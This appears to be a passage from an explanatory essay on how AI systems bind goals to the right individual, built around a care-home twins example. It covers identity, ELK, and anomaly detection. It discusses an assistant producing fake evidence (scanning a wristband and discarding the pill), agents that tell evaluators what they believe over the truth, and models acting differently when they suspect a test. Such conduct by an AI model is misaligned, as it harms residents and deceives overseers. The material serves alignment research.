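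De Freitas and Rips tested what people say about such cases. In a story where scientists copied the participant and the original stayed alive, 87% said only the original was them. In another experiment, where the original died and the story described waking up as the copy, 32% identified with the copy alone. That share fell to 16% when the scientists revived the original, as one would expect if the candidates compete for a single identity.

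A true division gave different results. A man called Derek steps into a teleporter, which sends a perfect version of him to each of two houses and leaves nobody behind. When asked who was Derek, 62% of participants said both. When asked who could get into bed with Derek's wife, 57% said both. De Freitas and Rips take this drop as a sign that people don't fully mean it, but five points is small. Their other evidence is that only 26% of participants who imagined being in both houses reported two streams of consciousness at once. But people can believe things they can't picture, as physicists do about extra dimensions.

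### Why more facts don't settle it

Suppose that before the operation a nurse had told several assistants to give Ana a heart pill every day, and that their designers had given them different rules for who counts as Ana.

| Rule | Who Ana is after the operation | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Closest continuer | Nobody, because of the tie | It lapses |
| Same organism | The old body, if machines keep it alive | The old body gets the pill |
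| Whoever continues her psychologically | The question doesn't matter | Left and Right each get a pill |

The assistants could agree about every cell and memory, and about what each action would lead to, and still disagree about what to do, because they disagree about which outcomes are good. A wristband scan can reduce doubt about whether the woman in the armchair is Ana or Bea, but no scan would help with this disagreement.

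Even one author might want different rules for different goals. Left and Right both have a heart condition, so the nurse would presumably want both to get pills. If Ana owed someone £100, the lender shouldn't collect it twice. If the home had promised her the room with a view, it has only one such room to give. These cases are easier to settle when the author states the goal's purpose and not only a name.

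Much larger goals, such as protecting "us" from extinction, have the same gap. Sauchelli points out that people with this goal seldom specify who "us" includes. If environmental damage led our descendants to evolve into a new species with minds much like ours, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but it is debatable whether we would be. On some views, certain AI systems might also count as "us".

### Which one is "this assistant"?

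Nobody can divide a person, but operators routinely copy, pause and replace AI systems. Suppose the manager of the care home says, "Only this assistant may unlock the medicine cabinet." "This assistant" could refer to several things. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares the main candidates to ask which of them, if any, would be a mind. But the staff need to know which one the rule covers, whether or not any of them is a mind.

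A particular machine is a poor candidate, because one conversation may run on servers in New York, Texas and California in turn, and one chip may handle many conversations at once. The *weights*, the numbers a model learned in training, are easier to identify, but thousands of unconnected conversations share them.

Beckmann and Butlin think a single model's part in a single conversation is a more promising candidate for an individual. As a model processes each token, it stores results that it uses for later tokens, and these can include plans. Before Claude wrote the second line of a rhyme, its activations already represented the last word, "rabbit". If another model takes over halfway through the line, it can't use the stored results, so it has to process the text again and may end the line with "habit" instead. The same model on a new server also has to process the text again, but it produces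 almost exactly the same results. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers to count the whole conversation as one individual, whichever models run it.

A *persona*, a stable character that a model adopts, is another candidate. Some users write to Chalmers that long conversations have brought out a conscious being, which he suggests calling "Aura". Beckmann and Butlin took a model that was behaving like Aura and edited its stored results from earlier turns, leaving the text alone. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the edit, and a language model every time afterwards. So a persona seems to persist partly through these stored results, although this was a small test on one model. It is still uncertain whether personas have clear boundaries.

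The table shows whether the manager's permission would still apply after four different events.

| What "this assistant" means | Same model, new server | New model takes over the conversation | New conversation, same model and persona | Persona changes during the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| One model in one conversation | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The conversation, whatever model runs it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
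| One persona of one model in one conversation | Yes | No | No | No |
| One persona of one model, in any conversation | Yes | No | Yes | No |

If the manager gave permission because this model had behaved well in its usual persona, the last row probably comes closest to what the manager wanted. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes an account in which an AI system of a given kind remains the same one as long as it is equally trustworthy in the same situations. That criterion suits the manager's permission, but it wouldn't help determine which of two equally trustworthy assistants had left the cabinet open. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) similarly says that two systems can share one "functional self" and still be separate candidates for moral concern.

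When an assistant is asked what it means by "I", its answer may only reflect its training, so asking won't settle what the word refers to. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trains models on five different answers, including the weights, a single instance and the whole family of related models, each with its own rules for what the model would survive.

Copying also creates a practical version of Parfit's case. Suppose the assistant promises at eleven to give Ana her pill at noon. At half past eleven, the operator copies the conversation so that two robots can share the work. Both now have a record of making the promise, and if both keep it, Ana gets a double dose. To prevent this, the operator needs to assign the promise to one robot before noon, but doesn't need to know which robot is the original.

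## The individual and the evidence for it

Anyone who checks whether Ana got one pill or two has to rely on signs, such as her face on a camera, a tick in her record or a nurse's report that she is well. An assistant's goal can be about Ana or about these signs. Usually the two goals lead to the same actions, because looking after Ana is the easiest way to produce the signs. The goals conflict when the assistant can produce the signs more easily without looking after her.

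### Goals defined on sensor readings

A goal about signs has the advantage that it survives a change of ontology. Let $o$ be everything the assistant's sensors record, including what staff tell it, and let $U(o)$ be the utility of that record. Under a world model $M$, the expected utility of a plan $a$ is

$$\sum_o P_M(o \mid a)\,U(o).$$

A new model changes the probabilities, but $U$ does not refer to hidden states, so it does not need translating. The new model can contain residents, moving bodies or quantum fields, as long as it predicts readings from the same sensors. $U$ would need translating only if the sensors changed.

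The disadvantage is that any two states of the home with the same readings have the same utility, even if Ana is well in one and ill in the other. Suppose utility is 1 if the record shows a scan of Ana's wristband followed by "pill given", and 0 otherwise. The assistant considers three plans:

| Plan | Chance that Ana gets her pill | Chance that the record says so |
|---|---|---|
| Find Ana, check who she is and give her the pill | 95% | 95% |
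| Give the pill to whoever is wearing Ana's cardigan, and scan a copy of Ana's wristband | 60% | 98% |
| Scan a copy of Ana's wristband and throw the pill away | 0% | 99.9% |

The assistant will choose the third plan. It hasn't confused Ana with Bea, so better tracking wouldn't change its choice.

Designers can create this problem unintentionally. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* describes an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and earned the reward. The paper proposes treating feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. Under this proposal, if a nurse approves a video of Bea taking Ana's pill, mistaking her for Ana, the assistant should learn that it is good for Ana to take the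 pill. This requires knowing what the nurse believed, and the assistant still has to work out which woman was in the video.

More sensors would make the signs harder to fake. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) discusses this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, where the cameras could watch one another. ARC recommends many independent sensors but doesn't want to depend on them, because a sophisticated enough system might defeat them all. It also thinks it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

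### The pointers problem

The alternative is to define the goal in terms of Ana herself. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why this is difficult even if the person setting the goal is perfectly rational. Most of what people care about, including other people, consists of latent variables in their models of the world. A nurse's eyes receive only light, from which she infers that Ana is there. But she wants Ana to be well, not just to believe that Ana is well. Her values therefore depend on the true state of something she knows only as a variable in her model.

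That variable may not match anything in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. The *pointers problem* is to determine what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "corresponds" means. An AI system that tries to help someone may predict badly if it uses her model, but if it uses its own, the things she cares about may not be defined in it.

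The system can't avoid the problem by asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds. People might rank a world lower when they notice mass graves in a news broadcast, and the system might infer that they prefer killings to stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the system's actions instead works only if they can predict what those actions will do.

Watching what people do isn't enough either, because their choices depend on what they expect and don't show what they want in matters they can't influence. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is happy, without ever being able to act on that hope or find out whether it is true. Wentworth later added the case of someone who pays to have their name engraved on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If the engraver leaves the name off, the customer may never know, but would still have wanted it there.

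A reviewer of the post argued that the problem is important but very similar to de Blanc's, with a person and an AI system in place of one agent's old and new models. The reviewer also objected that people don't have fixed world models, because they learn. The suggested solution is to define the reward $r$ on a loose model that leaves most of the world's workings open. Every detailed hypothesis then includes a map $\iota$ from its own states to those of the loose model, so that the reward in a detailed state $s$ is

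$$r(\iota(s)).$$

A person can then learn physics without losing track of what she cares about, because each hypothesis already specifies what counts as Ana. But when twins look and behave alike, a hypothesis that identifies body 1 as Ana can still fit the evidence as well as one that identifies body 2 as Ana. The reviewer leaves open what a learning agent can achieve when observations can't distinguish its hypotheses.

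Abram Demski, who named the problem in earlier posts, separates several difficulties that Wentworth's post combines. One is a mismatch between ontologies, which Demski illustrates with depression. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI system might model each of these problems in detail but have no variable for depression. It shouldn't convince people that they are cured, or go back to the cruder model that treats depression as one condition.

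Wentworth favours looking for the best translation between the two models, but Demski points out that there may not be a good one. Demski would instead have the system use models that, by people's own standards, track what they care about. A patient can believe that a psychiatrist can judge better than she can how depressed someone is, even if she doesn't understand the psychiatrist's theory. The system's estimates have to agree with the truth rather than with the person's opinion, because the system could make her opinion agree with its estimates by deceiving her. By this standard, the nurse needs good reason to believe that the assistant is usually right about which woman is Ana, even when she herself would be wrong, but she doesn't have to understand a model of moving bodies.

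In the discussion of Demski's proposal, one commenter thought the ghost example posed little difficulty, because someone who stops believing in ghosts will still want to protect her family, and most of her values never depended on ghosts. Demski had already described a harder case, in which a person's whole morality rests on her ancestors' ghosts and she wouldn't trust her own first reaction to losing her belief in them. Another commenter noted that people who light incense for ghosts may also do it to conform or because they like incense, so discovering that there are no ghosts doesn't settle whether to help them light it.

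Demski also pointed out that training feedback on a system's outputs can't show whether the system has learned the intended concept or has learned to predict the feedback. This applies directly to Ana.

### Getting a system to report what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* means getting an AI system to report information it has about things people can't check. ARC says the core difficulty is learning to map between the system's model of the world and a person's. Suppose a nurse asks, "Is Ana in the armchair?" A *direct translator* finds whatever represents Ana in the assistant's own model and reports where she is. A *human simulator* works out what the nurse would conclude from the evidence she can see and reports that conclusion.

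*Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the simulator as translating only the observations from the system's model into the person's, and then inferring everything hidden as the person would. ARC's *ELK prize results* compares a world where the diamond is safe with one where someone has stolen it and hacked the camera to show identical images. The simulator has to give the same answers in both worlds, whereas a direct translator can give different ones if the system's model includes the theft.

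Some evidence suggests that AI systems have knowledge they don't reliably express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can extract information about what is true from a model's activations without labelled examples. V-JEPA 2's features showed whether a closed box held a ball, even when its predictions left the ball out.

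### Why correct feedback is not enough

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training on feedback about behaviour can't guarantee an honest agent. They call an answer honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable given what it observes. An honest answer can be false, as when a football referee trusts a linesman who is right 99% of the time but wrong on this call. But if an agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, its honest answer is the true one. Rewarding true answers then rewards honesty, so correct feedback seems enough to guarantee an honest agent.

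Correct feedback can reward a simulator as much as an honest agent. Let $Y$ be the true answer and $E$ the evaluator's best guess. The evaluator can reward only answers that match $E$. Suppose $E = Y$ in every training situation, but not in some situation outside training. An honest agent that always knows the answer says $Y$, and a simulator says $E$. Both get the highest possible reward throughout training, so a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally successful agents may produce either one.

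For example, suppose a nurse trains the assistant by asking which twin is in the armchair, and her wristband checks are always right. Later, the twins swap wristbands. The assistant has tracked both women all day and knows that the woman in the chair is Bea. An honest assistant says "Bea", but a simulator says "Ana" because the nurse would conclude that from the wristband.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent is a simulator, because only a simulator can get the highest reward.

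### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that training with perfect feedback may produce a simulator, not that it will. This result assumes that the training method does not favour any agent over others that do equally well. Real methods tend to favour some solutions, and could happen to favour honest ones. The theorem also does not cover methods that examine an agent's internal workings as well as its answers.

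*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* trains a language model under a range of standards of oversight, in the hope that, once in use, it will answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. This may work, but it depends on how the model generalises, which feedback alone can't guarantee.

Friedl and colleagues also make several assumptions about questions and beliefs:

- The agent's model contains the same variables as the real environment, and the developers agree on what they are.
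- Every variable has a unique name, and each question asks for the value of one variable.
- The agent is never mistaken about what it observes.
- The agent answers with a single best guess, not a probability.
- The evaluator reasons with a correct model of the world.

The result about predictable mistakes has further conditions, including that the agent's answer affects nothing but its reward.

Names in the theorem are unique, so "Ana" picks out the same variable for everyone. In the care home, an assistant whose entry for Ana has been tracking Bea could honestly report that Ana is in the armchair, but the report would be about Bea, so honesty wouldn't fix the assistant's references. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be if the question concerned a variable that matched nothing in the agent's model. Since their theorem applies even when every name has a clear referent,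 fixing the assistant's references wouldn't make it honest.

### Gliders and the usual cause

ARC proposes solving this by looking inside a system's model for what causes the evidence. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates the approach with the Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that are either alive or dead and change at each step according to fixed rules. A *glider* is a moving pattern of five live cells. After four steps in empty space, it reappears one square to the right and one square down.

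In a thought experiment, scientists don't know the rules and can see only two cells, A and B, 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each cell is alive 0.1% of the time. If the cells were independent, A would be alive and B would be alive exactly 100 steps later 0.0001% of the time. In fact this happens 0.01% of the time, 100 times as often. The scientists suspect that an object travels from A to B. They call it a glider but don't know what it looks like.

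They then train a model to predict the two sensors' readings. To get the frequency right, the model must contain something that connects A with B, but it doesn't need an entry for gliders. The model in ARC's example fills a grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and runs the rules for 1,000 steps, so it contains gliders only as patterns among its cells.

The scientists try to explain the connection by how the model works. If they treat all the cells as independent, they predict no connection. If they add that a glider sometimes forms and meets nothing in its path, the predicted frequency rises to about 0.004%, which is 40 times the rate for coincidence but still below the observed rate. When a new signal arrives, they can check whether a glider formed in the model and had a clear path. If so, the signal had its usual cause.

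Other patterns could occasionally produce the same signal, such as an "acorn" that starts between the sensors and spreads until it reaches both. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the connection and acorns for the rest. ARC would look for an explanation that accounts for, for example, at least 99.9% of the connection in the training data but doesn't account for the new signal. If one exists, the signal may not come from a glider. An explanation that ignores acorns still accounts for 99.99% of the connection, so the test flags signals from acorns.

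It would also flag a real glider with an unusual origin, such as one from a "glider gun", a pattern that emits a stream of gliders. ARC therefore suggests looking for the *latest common cause* of the two signals. How the glider formed would then matter less, but the same glider would have to set off both sensors. If one glider passes A and a different one passes B 100 steps later, the test should reject the signal, even though the sensors' readings are the same.

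The care home needs this distinction. Monday's enrolment and today's wristband scan usually match because the same woman was present for both. If Bea is wearing Ana's wristband, the records match for another reason. A goal about the woman who caused both records would be about a person, even though the records identify her. But the method has to learn the usual cause from clean examples. If the twins had often exchanged wristbands during training, matching records from two different women could also be usual.

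The test would also reject perfect copies. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a robber replaces the diamond with an exact replica between two frames of video. A diamond normally looks the same in both frames because its atoms stay in place despite small disturbances, but here it looks the same because the robber made a copy. ARC applies the same reasoning to people, so a system that has to move someone across a room shouldn't kill her and put a perfect copy on the other side. The test would even reject an atomic replica of a strawberry. Rejecting a replica seems right for a child's blanket, but someone who wants a strawberry to eat might reasonably accept one.

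### How far this work has got

ARC has not yet turned the idea into a working method. In a 2026 overview of ARC's work, one of its researchers writes that nobody has stated the usual-cause test as a precise mathematical conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner". ARC is concentrating instead on how to explain a neural network's behaviour. Paul Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, estimates in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that it has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still expects explanations of neural networks to help define goals by the causes of what people observe, but says ARC has done little recent work on this.

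It is also unclear how unusual a cause has to be before it counts as a different one. If a thief tries a new kind of drill and the guard stops him in a new way, the diamond is still in the vault, but not for quite the same reason as before. A test that raises an alarm whenever anything is new would be of little use in a care home. In a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who has rejoined ARC says that most of the questions raised there about finding explanations have much clearer answers at ARC in 2026 than they did a year earlier.

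Experiments have made some progress on simpler versions of the problem. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tests detectors on language models trained to behave abnormally in some situations. The detectors use the models' internal features, and on some tasks they distinguish normal from abnormal cases well. ARC has suggested a test closer to the case of the twins. A program must distinguish one glider that crosses two sensors from two gliders timed to look like one. ARC expects that ordinary training on labelled examples would be enough to solve this, but that solving it by identifying the usual cause would be much harder.

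## Testing whether a system has the right individual

To test whether the assistant looks after the right woman, testers need a way to tell the twins apart that the assistant can't use. In a trial, each twin could carry a radio tag hidden from the assistant. Ordinary performance measures aren't enough, because an assistant that gives Ana's pills to Bea can still score well for delivering pills to a resident on time.

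### Five kinds of referent error

| Error | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Exchanges two individuals | The entry for Ana follows Bea, and the entry for Bea follows Ana |
| Merger | Treats two individuals as one | One entry contains both twins' allergies |
| Split | Treats one individual as two | Ana comes back from the hairdresser and gets a second entry |
| Substitution | Takes a look-alike for the individual | Ana is away, and Bea gets her pills |
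| Pursuit of signs | Produces the evidence without serving the individual | The assistant scans Ana's wristband and throws the pill away |

Sorting the errors helps because they need different remedies. Relabelling two tracks corrects a swap, but correcting a merger requires working out which observations came from which individual. Better tracking does not correct a system that pursues signs of an individual instead of the individual.

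Hospitals make several of these errors. In *Near Miss*, Rosa, Bolton-Maggs and Molloy (2026) analyse 992 reports made in 2025 to SHOT, the UK scheme for reporting transfusion hazards. In each case, staff took blood from the wrong patient or put another patient's details on the tube, but nobody was harmed. Five reports involved confusion between twins. In one case, a request form had the wrong bed number, and staff took blood from the patient in that bed.

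In one case of merged patient records, a midwife registered a pregnant woman under the hospital number of another patient with the same first name, surname and year of birth. Their full dates of birth differed, but the midwife assumed this was a clerical error and changed the record. The laboratory discovered the mistake because the woman's blood group didn't match the earlier result.

### Changing one thing at a time

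A good test compares two versions of an episode that differ in only one respect, so the testers know what caused any difference in the assistant's behavior.

| The one change | What the assistant should do | Error the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The twins exchange places out of view | Follow any clue to the exchange, or ask if there is none | Swap |
| Ana changes her hair and clothes | Keep one entry for her | Split |
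| Bea starts to use the name "Ana" | Keep the women apart and ask which one a request means | Merger or substitution |
| Someone combines the twins' records | Notice the contradictions and stop | Merger |
| Ana leaves the building but her wristband stays behind | Report that she isn't there | Substitution or pursuit of signs |

Before running the exchange test, testers have to decide what a perfect observer could know. If the twins pass behind a hedge and come out looking and moving alike, nobody could tell which is which, so the assistant should become uncertain. If one twin limps, the assistant should be able to tell which is which. A test that includes only the second case would reward an assistant that always guesses.

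Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, built a shell game in which three identical cups or cards change places five times in view of the camera. Each object moves less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour between frames, so a careful viewer can always follow it. All the existing models they tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, scored close to 33%, the score expected from guessing.

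Most of the models were almost perfect when nothing moved, but their accuracy dropped sharply after a single swap. Evidently they could locate the ball at the start but could not track it. These models date from early 2026 or before. Liu and Lee also trained one model, Molmo2, to write out each object's path before answering, and it got more than 90% right.

In an older benchmark of cup games, some videos leave other cues in place, such as transparent or distinctive cups. Gemini 3 Pro got 80% right on the full set, but 31% on the 65 videos with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap.

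The name test should include names that are similar but not identical. Weatherford and colleagues describe a clinician who ordered psychiatric drugs for a newborn after mistaking the baby's record, under "MC [male child] Jane Doe", for the mother's. In the test with combined records, testers should check how the assistant handles contradictory evidence, since the midwife noticed the contradiction and then explained it away.

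Removing Ana can reveal two errors. If the assistant gives Bea the pills, it has substituted a look-alike. If it scans Ana's abandoned wristband and records "pill given", it is pursuing signs that Ana got her pills instead of getting them to her. Some of the memory systems described earlier would probably fail a similar test, since they returned a fact about a namesake whenever the fact about the right person was missing.

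An assistant that always reported Ana missing would pass this test, so testers also need episodes in which she is there. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* shows how much caution can reduce task completion. One method acted only when it had enough evidence for its choice of target, and it never acted on the wrong one. But it completed only 31.7% of the tasks and correctly asked for clarification in another 8.3%. In the remaining 60%, it held back even though the available information identified the target.

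### When the world model changes

Testers can check a change of ontology by running the old and new models on the same episodes:

1. Before retiring the old model, record many episodes, including some in which the twins meet.
2. Run both models on the recordings.
3. At fixed moments, have each model outline the woman it takes to be Ana and the woman it takes to be Bea. An outline on a picture means the same thing whatever entries a model has.
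4. Compare the outlines with each other and with the hidden tags.
5. Count the disagreements by type.

If the new model outlines Bea as Ana and Ana as Bea, it has swapped them. If it outlines one woman for both names, it has merged them. If it has two entries for Ana and outlines her once for each, it has split her. An outline around a visitor who resembles Ana is a substitution, and an outline around her wristband suggests that the goal is now attached to a sign. The new model may also find nobody, which is correct if Ana is out.

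The tags matter because the models can agree and both be wrong. If the old entry for Ana had been tracking Bea for a month, a perfect translation would preserve the mistake. The tags also show when a disagreement is an improvement.

The pattern of errors helps identify the cause. If the translation matched Ana's old entry to Bea, the new model will usually outline the wrong twin from the first episode on. If the translation was right but the new tracker is unreliable, the errors will be scattered and tend to follow meetings between the twins.

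Thousands of episodes can show that one translation worked, but they test the translation method only once. The search for a translation may settle on either twin depending on where it starts, so testers should repeat the whole procedure from different starting points. Even if ten out of ten runs succeeded, the method's failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

### Exchanging two people inside the model

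Behaviour alone doesn't show which part of a model guides an action. Testers who can edit the model's internal state can swap its representations of the twins, Ana and Bea, and see whether its action changes accordingly. Suppose Ana is in the armchair, Bea is by the window, and the assistant is told to take Ana her pills. If the assistant finds Ana through the representation the testers have identified, it should go to the window after the swap.

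The experiments on binding tags in language models used this method, and their controls are useful here too. Swapping the representations twice should restore the original action. Adding random numbers of a similar size, or swapping the representations of two other residents, should leave the action unchanged.

A positive result shows that the representation helps determine the action in the episodes tested, but not that it is connected to the right woman. If the entry for Ana has been tracking Bea, and Bea's has been tracking Ana, exchanging the entries will still redirect the assistant, from Bea to Ana. Testers therefore also need to have the women themselves change places in view of the camera and check that each woman's representation follows her.

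A positive result also doesn't rule out other ways of choosing the same action. The assistant might use the representation when Ana is nearby but rely on room numbers when she is out of sight. A negative result is hard to interpret because the model may store the same information in several places, and the testers may have changed only one.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the assistant makes no errors in $n$ independent trials. If its true error rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. To say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below $p$, testers need this probability to be at most 5%:

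$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

For an error rate of 0.1%, this takes 2,995 trials. One error raises the number to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. Testers should fix the number of trials in advance, because stopping as soon as the record looks good makes the result seem stronger than it is.

Independence is harder to achieve than a large number. Running one recording 30 times mostly tests the same situation 30 times. If each episode has $m$ repeats and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is

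$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 100 episodes, 30 repeats of each and a correlation of 0.5 between repeats, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 194 independent ones. If the system made no errors, the upper limit on its error rate would then be about 1.5%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would give. Testers can't estimate the correlation from a record with no errors, so they would have to estimate it from other data or count each episode once.

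An error rate should be estimated only from trials in which the system could have made the error. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, the cautious method had no wrong targets in 300 runs, but it acted in only about 95 of them. Even if those 95 runs were independent, the upper limit on its error rate when it acts would be 3.1%, compared with 1% if all 300 runs were counted. They were not fully independent, since the 300 runs came from five models attempting the same 60 tasks.

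Paired episodes need a different calculation. Suppose testers run each of 200 episodes twice, once with a change of clothes and once without. In 12 pairs the assistant is right only without the change, and in 2 it is right only with it. In the other 186 pairs it is right both times or wrong both times, so those pairs give no evidence about which version is harder. If the clothes made no difference, each of the remaining 14 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only 1.3% of the time.

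### Why look-alikes need their own sample

A random sample can miss the cases that matter most. Suppose look-alikes are present in 1% of episodes, and the assistant confuses them in 5% of those but makes no other mistakes, so its overall error rate is 0.05%. It then has a 22% chance of making no errors in 3,000 random episodes. Testers could correctly report an overall error rate below 0.1%, even though the assistant fails in one in 20 episodes with look-alikes. Testing 60 episodes with look-alikes would give them a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

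Face recognition has this weakness. Algorithms that rarely confuse unrelated people mistake most identical twins for each other. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) found that five accurate algorithms also falsely matched about 80% of same-sex fraternal twins. General progress in face recognition had not improved performance on same-sex twins.

A few algorithms told many identical twins apart, but they also failed to match two photographs of the same person. A test with only pairs of different people would have made these algorithms look good. Testers therefore need to measure both false matches and missed matches on the same twins.

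*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) still lists twins as an exception to the high accuracy of the best current systems, which can find a person's old portrait among 12 million others. About 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins, so a random sample can miss a problem that a large care home could encounter.

Another sensor may help tell look-alikes apart. *Analysis of Iris Images from Twins Day* (Matey, Grother and Quinn, 2020) cites a small study by John Daugman in which identical twins' irises matched no better than strangers' did. According to NIST, the US standards institute, Daugman later found a slight resemblance between twins' irises, and it was much stronger when at least some newer neural networks were used to compare them. A newer recognition system can therefore be worse at a distinction that an older one made well, so the look-alike tests are worth repeating after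 every upgrade.

### Weighting errors by harm

Giving Bea the wrong glass of water matters less than giving her Ana's pills. If $p_k$ is the rate of error in tasks of type $k$, $f_k$ is the share of tasks of that type, and $c_k$ is the harm from one error, the expected harm per task is

$$\sum_k f_k\,p_k\,c_k.$$

Suppose two assistants each deliver water half the time and pills half the time, and a mix-up does 1 unit of harm with water and 50 with pills, as before. The first assistant mixes up the recipients in 1% of its water deliveries but never in its pill deliveries. The second mixes them up in 0.1% of its pill deliveries but never in its water deliveries. The second assistant makes a tenth as many errors but does five times as much harm.

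Harm also depends on which people are mixed up. In 336 of the 719 cases where Rosa and colleagues had both people's blood groups, the intended patient could have received incompatible red cells. Other checks usually prevent this. The International Society of Blood Transfusion's *moments that matter* counts 32 such transfusions in reports to SHOT from 2016 to 2024, compared with 2,593 near misses. Of the 21 between 2017 and 2022, two were fatal and four caused serious illness.

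A weighted average can't replace a separate limit for the worst errors. If a care home will accept one fatal mix-up in 100,000 doses, showing that an assistant meets that limit would take 300,000 independent trials without a fatal mix-up. Running that many trials with real residents is impractical, and simulated residents may not confuse the assistant in the same ways. A more practical approach would be to require a second check before each dangerous dose and test whether that check catches mistakes introduced on purpose.

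### Wrong-person errors in practice

Hospitals can use their computer logs to find some orders placed for the wrong patient. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for a clinician who orders something for one patient, soon cancels it and then orders it for another. Researchers checked the method by telephoning clinicians shortly afterwards to ask whether the first order had been a mistake.

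Studies that match records across databases also provide error rates. *Record linkage without patient identifiers* matched HIV test results in two South African databases by the barcode on each sample, and estimated how many matches were false by comparing them with random pairs. *Concept and feasibility of privacy-preserving record linkage of cancer registry data* tried to find 1,437 German lung cancer patients in the records of their health insurers.

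| Setting | What went wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 21.4 million orders in a US health system, 2018 (Spector and colleagues) | A clinician placed an order for one patient, then moved it to another | 0.05% |
| HIV tests matched by barcode (*Record linkage without patient identifiers*) | The match was false | About 0.06% |
| The same HIV tests | The barcode had no match in the other database | 11.2% |
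| Cancer patients in insurers' records (*Concept and feasibility of privacy-preserving record linkage of cancer registry data*) | The search did not find the patient | 5.8% |
| Accurate face recognition algorithms, identical twins (Hanaoka and colleagues) | The algorithm accepted one twin as the other | More than 99% |
| AI agents that had to act without asking (*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*) | The agent used the right tool on the wrong target | 24–26% |

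These rates are not directly comparable. The hospital figure covers ordinary work but includes only mistakes that clinicians noticed and corrected. The AI agent figure comes from tasks chosen to be confusing, some of which had no identifiable target, so it doesn't show how often agents err in an ordinary office. Almost every run failed when the right target depended on time, as when several meetings concerned the same product launch, but no run failed when the difficulty was nearly identical records.

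The two rates for HIV tests show why a single accuracy figure can mislead. The barcode seldom merged two people's results, but it left many results unmatched. Some of those may have had no counterpart, so 11.2% is not the rate at which it split one person's results. The German study also couldn't determine why 83 patients were missing.

Reports to SHOT can't establish how often staff mix up samples, because nobody knows how many mix-ups go unnoticed. SHOT's *Near Miss (NM) Reporting* (2026) lists 992 reports of blood in the wrong tube in 2025, up from 899 in 2024, which could reflect more mistakes or better reporting. The laboratory can't detect a mix-up from the blood group if both patients have the same group, or if it has no earlier sample from the patient. A swap between Ana and Bea would pass this check, since identical twins normally share a blood group.

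The testers' records can also be wrong. Grother notes that an apparent false match in a face database may be one person with two identity numbers. If 0.06% of the labels in a test were wrong, even a perfect assistant would appear to make about two errors in 3,000 trials. Testers should therefore investigate every apparent error before counting it, and check some apparent successes.

### From tests to ordinary use

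A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. An assistant might check every patient's wristband when the corridor looks staged, but skip the check on a busy morning. Its clean record would then show only how it behaves when it suspects a test, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't help. Correct answers in training are similarly limited as evidence, because an honest agent and one that predicts its evaluator's beliefs can both produce them.

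Testers can make this less likely by changing one detail in recordings of ordinary days, such as which twin has the limp. They can also compare how often the assistant checks wristbands in tests and in normal work. A large difference would be a warning even if the assistant made no errors in the tests.

The hospitals' log method could also work for software agents. A monitor could count how often an agent sends a message to one Maria, recalls it within minutes and sends it to another. Comparing these counts could show whether a new safeguard reduces mistakes. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, used the method in a children's hospital system, where having a photograph in the patient's record was associated with 40% lower odds of such a correction. But the method detects only mistakes that someone corrects.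 If Bea swallows Ana's pill and nobody notices, the log will show an ordinary delivery.
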